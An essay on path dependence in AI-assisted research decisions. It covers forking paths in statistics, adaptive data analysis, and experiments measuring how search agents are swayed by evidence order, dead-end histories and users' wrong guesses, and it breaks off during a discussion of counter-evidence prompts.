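# Path Dependence in Sequential AI-Guided Research Decisions

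## What does it mean for research to depend on its path?

A process is path dependent when its later states depend on the sequence of its earlier ones. Social scientists apply the term to keyboard layouts, railway gauges and legal doctrines, where an early choice keeps shaping later ones long after the reasons for it have gone. Research is similar. Scientists decide what to ask next based on how they interpret earlier results, so what a field ends up knowing depends partly on what someone happened to ask near the start.

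AI systems now take part in research decisions, some by advising researchers and some by running projects themselves. If a system leans slightly toward one kind of question, it affects more than the current decision, because that decision determines which experiment the team runs and therefore what evidence the team has when it decides again. Path dependence alone does not determine whether the lean then grows, fades or stays about the same size.

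The idea comes from the economics of the 1980s. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled two technologies that each become more rewarding to adopt as more people adopt them, and found that small chance events early on can decide which one takes the market instead of averaging out. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave a similar account of the typewriter keyboard, in which QWERTY gained a slight early lead, typists learned it, and manufacturers found it cheaper to adapt the machines to the typists. The economic historian Puffert recounts critics' objection that people with foresight will avoid an outcome they can see is inferior, and answers that the interesting cases involve imperfect foresight. Research must be close to an extreme case of this, since a team that could foresee its results would not need the experiments.

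### The research cycle and where AI enters it

A line of research is a sequence of questions, experiments, results and interpretations, in which each interpretation suggests the next question. An AI system can influence every stage. It can propose questions or rank the ones a team has already listed, and it can pick the dataset, the baseline and the number of trials. It can affect what counts as a result by discarding some trials as broken or by grading the answers. It can also write the interpretation of the results.

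In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave language models summaries of machine-learning projects and asked which of two directions each project should take next. One project had built a system that generates research ideas and carries them out. More than 90% of its ideas ran successfully, but training had made the ideas simpler without improving the best of them, and ideas with longer reasoning ran less often. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended changing what the system learns from, taking the 90% as a sign that execution already worked. GPT-OSS 120B recommended improving execution, taking the lower rate on complex ideas as the bottleneck. Both answers fit the numbers. After its next experiment, a team that followed one recommendation would have different evidence from a team that followed the other.

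In that exchange the models advised a person, who would still decide and could refuse. A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments in a loop with little human direction. The boundary between adviser and agent is gradual. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets out six levels of autonomy. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments within a question that people have fixed, and at level 4 it formulates subsidiary questions itself. The step between these two levels matters most for path dependence, because beyond it a lean can change the question as well as distort the answer.

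Systems that feed their results back into the next step already exist, though the loops are mostly narrow. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working systems and placed nine in this closed-loop class. In seven of the nine, an internal score or an automated reviewer triggers the next run, and no outside check decides whether a hypothesis needs revising. (These labels are rough. When a second coder went over ten of the systems, the two agreed on the level of autonomy for only half.)

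People also still set the starting point. According to a table in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), they gave The AI Scientist, which writes whole machine-learning papers, a topic or a template. They gave Kosmos, which runs twelve-hour investigations, curated data and an objective. Adam, a robot scientist of the 2000s, received a logical model of yeast and a space of possible experiments. So a person usually makes the earliest and broadest choice in an AI-run project and is the source of any bias in that choice.

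### Forks, tilt and scatter

Much of what happens in a laboratory leaves no room for a lean. If a job crashes, somebody restarts it. A fork is a point in a line of research where more than one reasonable next step is open, and *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) gives a fair list of the typical ones: what to run next, which directions to abandon, which results deserve a closer look. The score that a project is trying to raise does not answer these questions. (Statisticians know a related problem, the garden of forking paths, which concerns choices in analysing a single set of data.)

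A tilt is a small, systematic lean toward one option at a fork, beyond what the evidence warrants. Scatter is the chance difference between repeated runs from the same start, and it has no consistent direction.

Trehan and Chopra's experiment gives a sense of both, although it measures neither exactly. They took 80 pairs of directions from 19 recent papers. In each pair, the paper's own authors had recommended one direction, and the other came from the future-work section of a similar paper. Eight models of the 2025 generation chose between the directions in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Depending on the model, they chose against the authors' recommendation in both orders for 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and changed their choice when the order changed for another 12.5% to 28.7%.

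The choices that survived reordering look like tilt, meaning a lean beyond what the evidence warrants, but the authors' own plans can't be used to confirm this. The models share some of these choices. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models went against the authors in both orders, compared with about eleven expected if each model had diverged independently at the average rate. Trehan and Chopra say that the alternative may sometimes have been the better direction, in which case the models agreed because they were right.

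Each model answered once per ordering, at the setting that suppresses most randomness, so the flips in its choices come from the position of the options rather than from chance draws. A bias toward the first option is systematic but unrelated to the content of the research, so if the options are ordered arbitrarily, it will affect a project much as random scatter does.

### An invented example

Suppose a team gives a language model a set of long programming tasks on which comparable models score about 60%, and it scores 20%. The model may be unable to do the tasks, or it may have the ability but something about the test keeps it from showing. The team can make only ten decisions, each leading to one experiment, and it consults an AI adviser every time. At the outset, the two explanations deserve equal attention, but the adviser leans slightly toward testing ability first. It recommends this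 55 times in 100, while an even-handed adviser would do so 50 times.

Suppose the team goes along and tries easier versions of the tasks, and the model passes two thirds of them. This result fits two explanations equally well: the model's ability runs out at some level of difficulty, or the model holds back only on hard tasks. But the most obvious next question is where the tasks become too hard, so the second experiment maps that threshold. Failures cluster on tasks that need long plans, so the third experiment tests planning. By the fifth decision, the team has a detailed picture of a planning deficit but has never measured effort.

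A team on the other branch might start by changing what the instructions say about the consequences of a low score. It sees the score rise from 20% to 27% and uses its second experiment to find out which wording caused the increase. Both teams have acted reasonably.

Each result suggests the next question, so the first of the ten decisions influences the other nine. If the decisions were independent, the adviser's lean would barely show in a single project. The team would run 5.5 ability tests on average instead of 5, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 1.6 in either direction. Over a hundred projects, the chance error in the average would fall to about 0.16, making the extra half a test detectable.

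This is also why scatter alone can make a path matter. Even if the adviser favored neither branch, chance would send about half of the teams down each one, and by decision five their records would look quite different. Their findings would disagree, though, and someone might notice. A tilt moves every team that uses the same adviser in the same direction, so their findings can agree for a reason unrelated to the failing model.

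### What kind of dependence?

Page (2006) warns in *Path Dependence* that the term had become a fashionable way of saying "history matters" and, as such, "no longer provides any analytic leverage". Every diagnosis reflects the history of the team that made it, so saying this about the team's final diagnosis does not explain it. One has to specify what depends on the history, on which part of it, and how.

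Page writes a process as *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *G*<sub>*t*</sub>(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>), where *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the history so far, *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the next outcome, and *G*<sub>*t*</sub> is a rule that may involve chance and may change over time. In the invented case, *x* is the kind of experiment the team runs next, about ability or about effort, and *h* is the team's record so far. Types of path dependence differ in what information the rule uses from *h* and in whether the effect of that history lasts.

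The distinction people most often miss is whether the dependence lasts, since the next outcome can depend on history even when the long-run result does not. In Page's example of the westward expansion of the United States, which regions filled up in 1852 depended on where people had gone in the previous three years, but the expansion itself might well have happened whichever way the early settlers went. Page calls dependence of the long-run result equilibrium dependence, though long-run dependence is a plainer name. The adviser's opening suggestion clearly shapes the team's second experiment, but it may not shape the diagnosis. An ability-first team may find that its planning explanation keeps failing to predict scores, turn to effort at decision seven, and reach the same diagnosis that an effort-first team reached at decision three. An audit showing only that the suggestion changed the second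 experiment would not establish whether it also changed the diagnosis.

However, Page defines the long run as a limit, while the team stops after ten decisions. He acknowledges that a process can take so long to settle that its equilibrium becomes "a meaningless prediction". An influence that would have disappeared by the hundredth experiment may still determine what the team publishes after the tenth.

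Processes can also depend on different parts of their past. Under Page's formal definition of early path dependence, outcomes after some cut-off depend only on what happened before it. Elsewhere in the essay, he says more loosely that early outcomes shape the probabilities of everything that follows without fixing it. The looser description suits research better, because a team making its ninth decision seldom ignores its eighth altogether. The team would show early path dependence if it wrote "planning deficit" into its project plan after the third experiment and judged every later proposal against that plan. It would show recent path dependence if it and the adviser considered only the last one or two results.

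*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of an agent that searched for better model designs, describes something close to recent dependence. The agent tended to propose hypotheses near its most recent accepted result, a habit the study calls success-chasing and attributes largely to the workflow around the agent. Early results can still influence where such a search leads. If each accepted result lies near the one before, the tenth may still lie near the first, even if the agent chose each hypothesis using only the latest result. Page makes the general point that a process can have recent dependence in its individual outcomes and early dependence in where it ends up.

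The order of past events can also matter. Page uses "phat", an anagram of "path", for cases where the next step depends on which events occurred but not on their order. Suppose the team has run two ability tests and two effort tests. If the tally alone determines what it does next, the order makes no difference. But the rise from 20% to 27% after the change of instructions looks like the first sign of a model holding back if it comes at decision one. At decision four, after three experiments that seem to establish a planning deficit, it looks like noise around a known ceiling. The same four experiments in a different order then lead to a different fifth, which is path dependence in Page's strict sense. Page adds that testing for the two kinds of dependence requires different statistical models, so counting how many experiments of each kind a team ran cannot detect an effect of order. Even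 when only the tally matters, an early experiment can influence more decisions than a late one, because it is in the tally for more of them.

Finally, early path dependence differs from the butterfly effect, or sensitivity to initial conditions. That term from chaos theory describes deterministic systems, in which the same start always gives the same course and a tiny difference at the start grows at each step. If an adviser always answered identical prompts identically and a laboratory's experiments always came out the same, changing one word in the opening prompt could change all ten decisions, in the same way every time. Under early path dependence, the first choice only changes the odds. Page compares it to the legal rule that past decisions should stand, which weights the law toward early rulings although courts can and do overturn them. An ability-first team can still get a surprising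 third result and change course. In the deterministic case, comparing one run from each starting prompt shows the whole effect of the changed word, but when the first choice only shifts the odds, the same comparison shows almost nothing, because random variation could have produced the same gap.

These distinctions don't identify which decisions in a sequence matter most. David thought random and transient factors have the most influence near the beginning. Page observes that scholars often assume this without arguing for it, while many empirical studies find that the recent past has more influence. Suppose the adviser leans by its five points at just one of the ten decisions and is even-handed at the rest. Would the lean affect the final diagnosis more at decision one, when it can still influence nine later choices, or at decision nine, when little evidence remains to correct it?

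## What do forking paths in data analysis explain, and what do they leave out?

Statisticians have studied forking paths most carefully within a single data set. After the experiment is over, the researcher still has to decide which participants to drop, which measure to analyse and which groups to compare, and often does so after looking at the data. These choices resemble the successive decisions in a line of research, except that they all draw on the same evidence, a difference that matters a lot.

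### Researcher degrees of freedom

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices in collecting, analysing and reporting data that can reasonably be made in more than one way. They read roughly 30 articles in a psychology journal to see how researchers treated implausibly fast reaction times. Some discarded the fastest 2.5%, and others discarded times under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the result they prefer.

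To see how much this matters, Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 samples of pure noise, starting from a design with 20 observations in each of two conditions, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if no real effect exists. Results conventionally count as significant when p is below 0.05, so a researcher who tests for a nonexistent effect should get a significant result 5% of the time.

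| What the researcher may vary | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Two correlated outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 observations per condition if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or testing its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Dropping or keeping one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome measure, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
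| All four | 60.7% |

The combined rate is much higher than the 36% or so that would result if the four freedoms were independent risks, because the options multiply. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four ways of comparing conditions make 72 possible analyses of the same noise.

Simmons and colleagues also produced an absurd finding using real participants and genuine data. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). Later in the article, Simmons and colleagues report that the full study had 34 students, a third song and a dozen or so questions. They had checked for significance after about every ten participants. The result also depends on adjusting for the age of each student's father,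 and without that adjustment p rises to 0.33.

### One analysis can be enough

The researcher in those simulations tries several analyses and reports one that worked. Many scientists don't do this, but Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that these scientists' p-values can still be misleading.

Let *y* be the data, φ the full set of analysis choices and *T* the resulting test. A researcher who fixes φ in advance computes *T*(*y*; φ). A researcher who goes fishing computes the test under many different φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken were concerned with *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), where the researcher runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.

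An invented example shows why running only one test doesn't help. A researcher has two unrelated outcome measures, plots both, and tests only the one with the bigger gap between the groups. If either gap would reach significance, the bigger one does. With no real effect and a test at the 5% level, that happens with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had tested both measures and reported the better result. The American Statistical Association had advised readers of a p-value to find out how many analyses the researchers ran, and which. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, replied that readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run on other data.

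Gelman and Loken's most detailed example is a study in which the psychologists Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink shirts. The data came from 100 online volunteers and 24 college students.

The first choice is whom to count. The study's rule admitted only women more than five days from the onset of menstruation, but 9 of the 24 students and 22% of the internet sample did not meet it and were still included. The internet sample had an age limit of 40 but included women up to 47. Beall and Tracy also excluded 31% of all participants for giving dates with too little precision or confidence, a standard that is easier to meet five days after onset than 22 days after.

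The researchers combined red and pink. Their theory ties shades of red to sexual attractiveness, so a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted it. Gelman and Loken suggest that the researchers could have made even white and grey fit, as bland colors that make a pink face stand out.

Researchers could also choose which days to count as fertile. Beall and Tracy used days 6 to 14 of the cycle and called this standard practice in their field, while two health websites list days 10 to 17 and days 12 to 17. In the same journal in the same year, Durante and colleagues published a study of fertility and voting that compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have dropped those days and cited the literature for doing so.

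Finally, the researchers found the pattern in both samples and reported it for both. If only the students had shown it, they could have said that older women, many of them married, have less reason to signal. If only the older women had shown it, they could have said that students want to avoid pregnancy. Gelman's *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) cites a count of 168 such options in one literature on fertility, reached by combining five ways to assess fertility, three ways to define the onset of menstruation, three ways to classify relationships, and other choices.

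Beall and Tracy answered that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, drawn from earlier published work. Gelman and Loken believe them, but argue that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and that each choice, made while looking at the data, feels like the only sensible one. It is a guess that Beall and Tracy would have analyzed other data differently. The best support for it is the study by Durante and colleagues, who started from a similar theory, made different choices at several of the same points and also found significance. The p-value therefore carries much less information than it seems to, though this doesn't show that the effect on shirts is false.

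### Do analyses that nobody ran count?

In *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (2017), Rubin objects that the forking-paths argument depends on one theory of testing. In the Neyman–Pearson approach, an error rate is the share of mistakes a procedure would make over endless new samples from the same population. Some of those samples would lead the researcher down a different path at a fork, so that path counts toward the error rate. Rubin accepts this and proposes halving the significance threshold for one fork and quartering it for two. But in Fisher's approach and the Bayesian approach, claims concern only the test that the researcher ran and the sample that the researcher drew, so he argues that the problem does not arise.

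Gelman and Loken partly agree. They call their own reasoning "somewhat paradoxical" and say that anyone who relies on p-values has to accept it. They also doubt that Bayesians can avoid the problem so easily. In a well-known experiment on extrasensory perception, students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time. A Bayesian who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, and who looks only at this comparison, will be more than 99% sure that the students did better than chance. To avoid that conclusion, the Bayesian has to start from a more skeptical assumption and consider the other comparisons too, including those nobody highlighted. So Rubin seems right that forks undermine a guarantee specific to one school of statistics, but a reader who sees only the most striking comparison can still be misled under any school.

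### Adaptive data analysis

Computer scientists have stated the same problem without p-values. An analyst has *n* records drawn at random from a population and asks *k* questions, each about the population average of some quantity between 0 and 1. The analyst answers each question with the average in the sample. The problem is to determine how wrong the worst of the *k* answers can be.

Suppose first that the analyst writes down all the questions before seeing any data. For a single question, the probability that the sample average differs from the true value by more than τ is at most 2e<sup>−2*n*τ²</sup>. For *k* questions, the probability that at least one average is off by more than τ is at most *k* times that bound. Because the exponential shrinks quickly as τ grows, a slightly larger τ offsets the factor *k*, and the worst error is of order √(log *k* / *n*). With 10,000 records and 1,000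 questions, this is about 0.03, ignoring constants. With a million questions, it is still only about 0.04.

This argument fails if the analyst chooses questions after seeing earlier answers, because the bound for a single question assumes that the question does not depend on the sample. The error can then reach order √(*k* / *n*), which is about 0.32 for the same numbers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a simple example. Each record holds 1,000 measurements, all of them pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst asks for the sample average of each measurement and notes only whether it is positive or negative. These averages typically miss zero by about 0.008, some upward and some downward. The analyst then flips the sign of every measurement whose average was negative, adds the measurements together,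 and rescales the total to have a standard deviation of 1. All thousand small errors now point the same way, so this combined score averages about 0.25 in the sample, although its true average is 0.

Only the last question in this example depends on earlier answers. The analyst could have planned the other thousand in advance. The damage comes from that last question, which combines the errors in all the previous answers, so even a short chain of choices can cause it.

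Splitting the data is the textbook remedy, but it makes each answer less precise because fewer records go into it. If the analyst gives each of the 1,000 questions its own fresh batch of ten records, no question depends on the data used to answer it, but an average over ten records has an error on the order of 0.32.

Machine-learning researchers usually keep back part of their data as a holdout set and use it to check a model trained on the rest. The first check is sound, but later ones can become unreliable if the researcher adjusts the model in response to the score and reuses the same holdout set. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records and 10,000 attributes, all unrelated to the label the analyst wanted to predict. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation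 with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a threshold in both, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%, the same as random guessing.

Their solution, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout set. When the training and holdout results roughly agree, the algorithm confirms this and reveals nothing more. When they disagree, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The analyst learns so little about individual holdout records that it is very hard to fit a model to their quirks, and in the simulation the false 63% disappeared.

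The figure of 0.32 is a worst case, in which the analyst's questions happen to align the errors as efficiently as possible. Real analysts usually have other aims. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues thought the harm was already clear in practice, and pointed to competitions run by the company Kaggle, where contestants repeatedly submit models to a public leaderboard and the organisers settle the final ranking on data that nobody has used before.

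Later retests did not support this prediction. Roelofs and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the public and final results of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and by 11 to 14 on the other. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse, because models that had gained on the old test set gained even more on the new one. If reuse had produced the earlier gains, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy.

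One plausible reason for the gap between theory and practice is that contestants mostly submit variations on the same few ideas, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer than a thousand separate questions. These findings are also seven years old and concern people. A closed-loop research agent that makes a thousand changes and keeps whatever raises a fixed internal score is closer to the worst-case analyst than a Kaggle contestant was. Researchers could measure how much closer as Recht and colleagues did, by scoring the agent's successive versions on data it has never touched.

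### When the forks lie between experiments

All of this assumes that the analyst keeps reusing the same data. If each experiment collects its own data, the statistical problem largely goes away, because the bound for planned questions requires only that the team fix each question before collecting the data to answer it. A team can choose its second question entirely on the basis of its first result, and the second answer will be as reliable as if the team had planned the question from the start.

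Fresh data also reveal earlier mistakes. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (Gelman and Loken, 2014) describes how the psychologists Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large and statistically significant relationship between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they gathered a large new sample and fixed the analysis in advance. The second study had a 99% chance of reaching significance if the first estimate was right, but the result was p = 0.59.

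Asking the same question of new data can expose a false answer, but it does not reveal a question that nobody asked. The team in the invented example tested its model's ability and never its effort. It could run every ability test on newly written tasks with a flawless analysis plan, and each finding could replicate. Its diagnosis could still be wrong, because the team never took the measurement that would have corrected it.

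More data of the same kind will not necessarily help either. In *Forking paths and workflow*, Gelman discusses a study by Gartzke (2007) on whether democracy or capitalism keeps countries from going to war with each other. The two go together so often that most of the historical record fits both theories. To separate them, Gartzke needed democracies that did not yet have capitalist economies and that went to war. Gelman thinks the decisive cases may have been the wars in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Adding another hundred peaceful pairs of rich democracies would have made the estimates look more solid without telling the theories apart. Observational researchers depend on such decisive cases having already happened, while in a laboratory someone has to choose to run the experiment that would produce them.

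However, analysts sometimes find answers in their data to questions nobody meant to ask. In a comment on Gelman's *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, a reader with decades of experience in Bayesian statistics recalled a set of cancer data in which the results depended heavily on the day of the week of the biopsy. The laboratory processed most samples the next day, but Friday's samples waited in the freezer until Monday. He had not expected this, and no analysis plan would have included it. He found it because he looked and the file recorded the day of the biopsy. Gelman and Loken likewise say that the most important hypotheses in their own research emerged only after they had looked at the data many times. Such unplanned discoveries are a strong argument for leaving some forks open. But they are limited to what someone has recorded, and a team that has never varied its instructions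 to the model has no data on effort.

In later remarks, Gelman goes further and treats forks as mostly desirable. "It is good to analyze data in different ways!" he writes, and the mistake "is to choose just one". He recommends running all the relevant comparisons and combining them in a multilevel model, which estimates them jointly and pulls the noisy ones toward the rest. He also describes applied statistics as a series of small discoveries, where an analyst may realize several times in an afternoon that the problem needs a different approach. One such discovery is that the research question is "unanswerable from the data we have here" and that the team needs to collect something else. For a line of research, this may be the most valuable result of an analysis, because it leads the team to reconsider its choice of experiment.

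Running all the comparisons works well within a data set, where 168 analyses take little more than computing time, but it does not carry over to experiments. A team that faces ten successive decisions with two options each, where every option leads to a different experiment, would need 2,046 experiments to explore the whole tree. If it has the resources for only ten, it will see one path and can only imagine the others for comparison, so much depends on where the options at each fork come from and what makes one of them look like the natural next step.

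## How does an AI's suggestion change what is asked next?

An AI adviser's recommendation when a team chooses between directions can influence later questions in four ways. It determines which evidence the team collects. It supplies an explanation that the team may apply to unclear results. It stays in the AI's context, along with the record of what followed. Finally, to act on it, the team builds code, data and metrics that make another step in the same direction easier. These four effects often act together, but a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

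### Four channels

The choice of evidence can steer a project even when no one makes a mistake. In the invented example, the ability-first team began with easier versions of the programming tasks. At its second decision, it knew how the score changed with difficulty but not how it changed with instructions. Even an impartial adviser with that record would find more to ask about difficulty.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes this kind of bias in The AI Scientist v2, a later version of the paper-writing system. The system produced 1,000 research ideas with the best published benchmark results in its prompt and another 1,000 without them. Without the results, 308 ideas named a benchmark, and these benchmarks were spread fairly evenly across levels of difficulty. With the results, 350 ideas named one, and the benchmarks were skewed toward easier ones, where published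 scores were already high. The system did not run the proposed experiments, but its finished papers generally follow its idea files. A project that starts on an easy benchmark is less likely to reveal where its method fails.

A suggested explanation can also narrow the evidence people gather if they test only what it predicts. In 1960 the psychologist Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically try 8-10-12. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so 8-10-12 also fitted and could not expose the mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts that 6 of the 29 got the rule right on their first attempt and 21 did eventually. Language models have a similar weakness. In the 1,200 rule-discovery games of *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models that relied more on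 confirming tests found the rule less often.

Such tests are often sensible, though. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains that they are close to the best strategy when the thing being sought is rare. They mislead when the hypothesis is a special case of a broader truth, as may be true for the ability-first team. If the model holds back on all hard tasks, it will also fail the ones that need long plans, and every planning test will come out as the team predicted.

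Two teams can interpret the same evidence differently. Suppose the model is allowed an hour but stops after ten minutes in its failed attempts. A team that already talks about a planning deficit will see this as a failure to work out the next step, and will test planning, while a team thinking about effort will see it as quitting early, and will vary the instructions. Economists have modelled this habit of treating ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes, and here it starts when the adviser brings up planning.

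By the fourth decision, the adviser's context contains write-ups of three ability experiments, including its own summaries. A language model bases its output on its context, so these write-ups can influence the next recommendation even if nobody on the team argues for planning. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong solutions in the context make a model's later attempts more likely to contain errors with a similar structure, even when the context marks the solutions as wrong. Cleaning up the context and further training aimed at the problem both helped, but neither fully restored the performance of a fresh start.

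The fourth channel is the time each further test takes. Say the team spent a week writing a program that generates tasks at twelve levels of difficulty and plots the scores. Another ability test now takes a day. The first effort test would take a week, because it needs new instructions, new logging and some way to measure effort. If the team expects to learn as much from either test, it should run the ability test.

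Nobody is biased in this case, because saving time and effort is a good reason to choose one test over another. But that saving exists only because of what the team did first. It can therefore turn a chance beginning into a lasting direction, much as typists' training did for QWERTY. Metrics can have the same effect less visibly. If the team's standard plot shows pass rates by difficulty, the team will interpret every new result in terms of difficulty.

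The argument for this last channel is that building tools for one step can reduce the resources needed for the next. The experiments described below don't test this, because they vary what a system or a person reads and don't let anyone build such tools.

### Search agents with a misleading start

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how an agent's starting conditions affect the evidence it finds and the answer it gives. They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question, a known answer and 19 to 29 short documents. In one world, the agent has to find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Because the names are invented, the agent can't answer from memory. It can run keyword searches, which return up to three titles with nine-word snippets, or open a document in full. It has a fixed number of calls, and each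 search or opening uses one.

Xiao and Yu ran ten models from five companies through this setup. In each comparison, they kept the question and the documents the same and changed only the agent's starting point.

**The order of the evidence.** The first search always returned the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one that was irrelevant. Each world had two versions, one with the misleading document first and one with the correct document first. The agent had three calls. Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points, and Xiao and Yu detected the effect in nine of the ten models. For the tenth, Fable 5, so many responses were empty that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

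The effect mostly disappeared when the agents did not have to search. Xiao and Yu put the full text of all the documents for and against the right answer into the prompt, again varying which kind came first. They found no effect of order in nine of the ten models, and a rise of 7.5 points in the other, Qwen3-Next. Search seems to make the models more sensitive to what they see first, which matters for research because no team starts with all its evidence. But the full-text version also let the models read without using up resources and shuffled the remaining documents, so search may not explain the whole difference.

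The agents went wrong in different ways. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened such a document in 193 of 200 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those 193. Opening more documents would probably have helped Opus 5, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol usually had the full text of the correct document and followed the misleading one.

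To test how past work affects an agent's search, Xiao and Yu filled the agent's context with ten search steps it had never taken, all following a trail that led nowhere. They then told it to continue, with twelve calls of its own. Because a long context might distract an agent whatever its content, they also used a control history of the same form and nearly the same length that went through irrelevant documents. They measured whether the agent ever switched to the trail that led to the answer.

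With no history, every model switched in every run. With the irrelevant history, all of them still did except Qwen3-Next, which switched in 87% of runs. With the dead-end history, Qwen3-Next switched in only 23.5% of runs, seven other models switched less often by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no change. Xiao and Yu could not include Fable 5 because its safety filter blocks invented histories. Most models therefore escaped the dead end in more than 80% of runs. The length of the context does not explain why they switched less often with the dead-end history.

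The agents showed no sign of persisting with a failing project because they had started it, as people often do. It made no detectable difference whether the notes described the failed work as the agent's own or another assistant's. If that result holds more widely, handing a project to a new agent along with the full notes would not remove the effect.

In a further exploratory test, the agents did the failed work themselves. Xiao and Yu arranged the results of the first five searches to favor the dead end, then let the search tool work normally. Most agents that ran another search switched. But many runs ended before that point, and stopping too early can leave a bad start uncorrected just as persistence can. Qwen3-Next reached a normal search in only 12.5% of runs, compared with 99.5% for Opus 5.

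In the third experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer without giving evidence, admitted to being unsure, and asked the agent to check. Each world had three documents supporting the wrong answer and three supporting the right one. With eight calls available, accuracy fell by 15.2 to 43.5 points for six models. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss, and Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5 because of its missing responses.

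A guess can also help. When the user suggested the right answer, accuracy was 2 to 30.5 points higher than with no suggestion. An adviser that never offered a hypothesis would lose this benefit.

Xiao and Yu recorded each search and each document opened, and found that GPT-5.6 Luna missed the opposing evidence mostly because its searches didn't return it. The searches returned at least one opposing document in 76% of runs without the guess and in 20.5% with it. Part of the reason may be mechanical. A keyword search returns documents that contain the words in the query, and the share of queries containing the suggested name rose from 14% without the guess to 79% with it. The experiment can't separate this effect from a preference for evidence that agrees with the guess.

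Qwen3-Next still found opposing documents in most runs, but the share of runs in which it opened one fell from 58% to 25.5%. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually found and opened the opposing evidence but still became less accurate. When MiniMax M2.5 had opened an opposing document, it gave the wrong answer in 45% of runs if the user had suggested that answer and in 23% if the user had not. In terms of the four channels, the user's guess changed which evidence GPT-5.6 Luna gathered and how MiniMax M2.5 interpreted the evidence it already had.

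The table gives the effects that Xiao and Yu measured, in percentage points.

| Model | Misleading document first: rise in wrong answers | Dead-end record: fall in switching | Wrong hypothesis: fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 | none detected |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | none detected |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | none detected |
| Fable 5 | uncertain | not run | excluded |
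| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | none detected | 21.5 |

A model's resistance to one kind of misleading start is weak evidence of its resistance to another. MiniMax M2.5 was the most sensitive to the order of the evidence but the least affected by a dead-end record. Opus 5 handled a wrong guess well but a misleading first document poorly. A laboratory that tested its adviser only for agreement with wrong guesses would have passed Opus 5 and missed the other two effects.

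### Does it help to tell the agent to look for counter-evidence?

Xiao and Yu also tried two short instructions on six of the models, in runs where the user had suggested a wrong answer. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. This instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 40 points, nearly as much as the 42 points the model had lost. GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5 each gained about 30 points, and Qwen3-Next gained 23. Sonnet 4.6, which hadn't lost accuracy, stayed about the same. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

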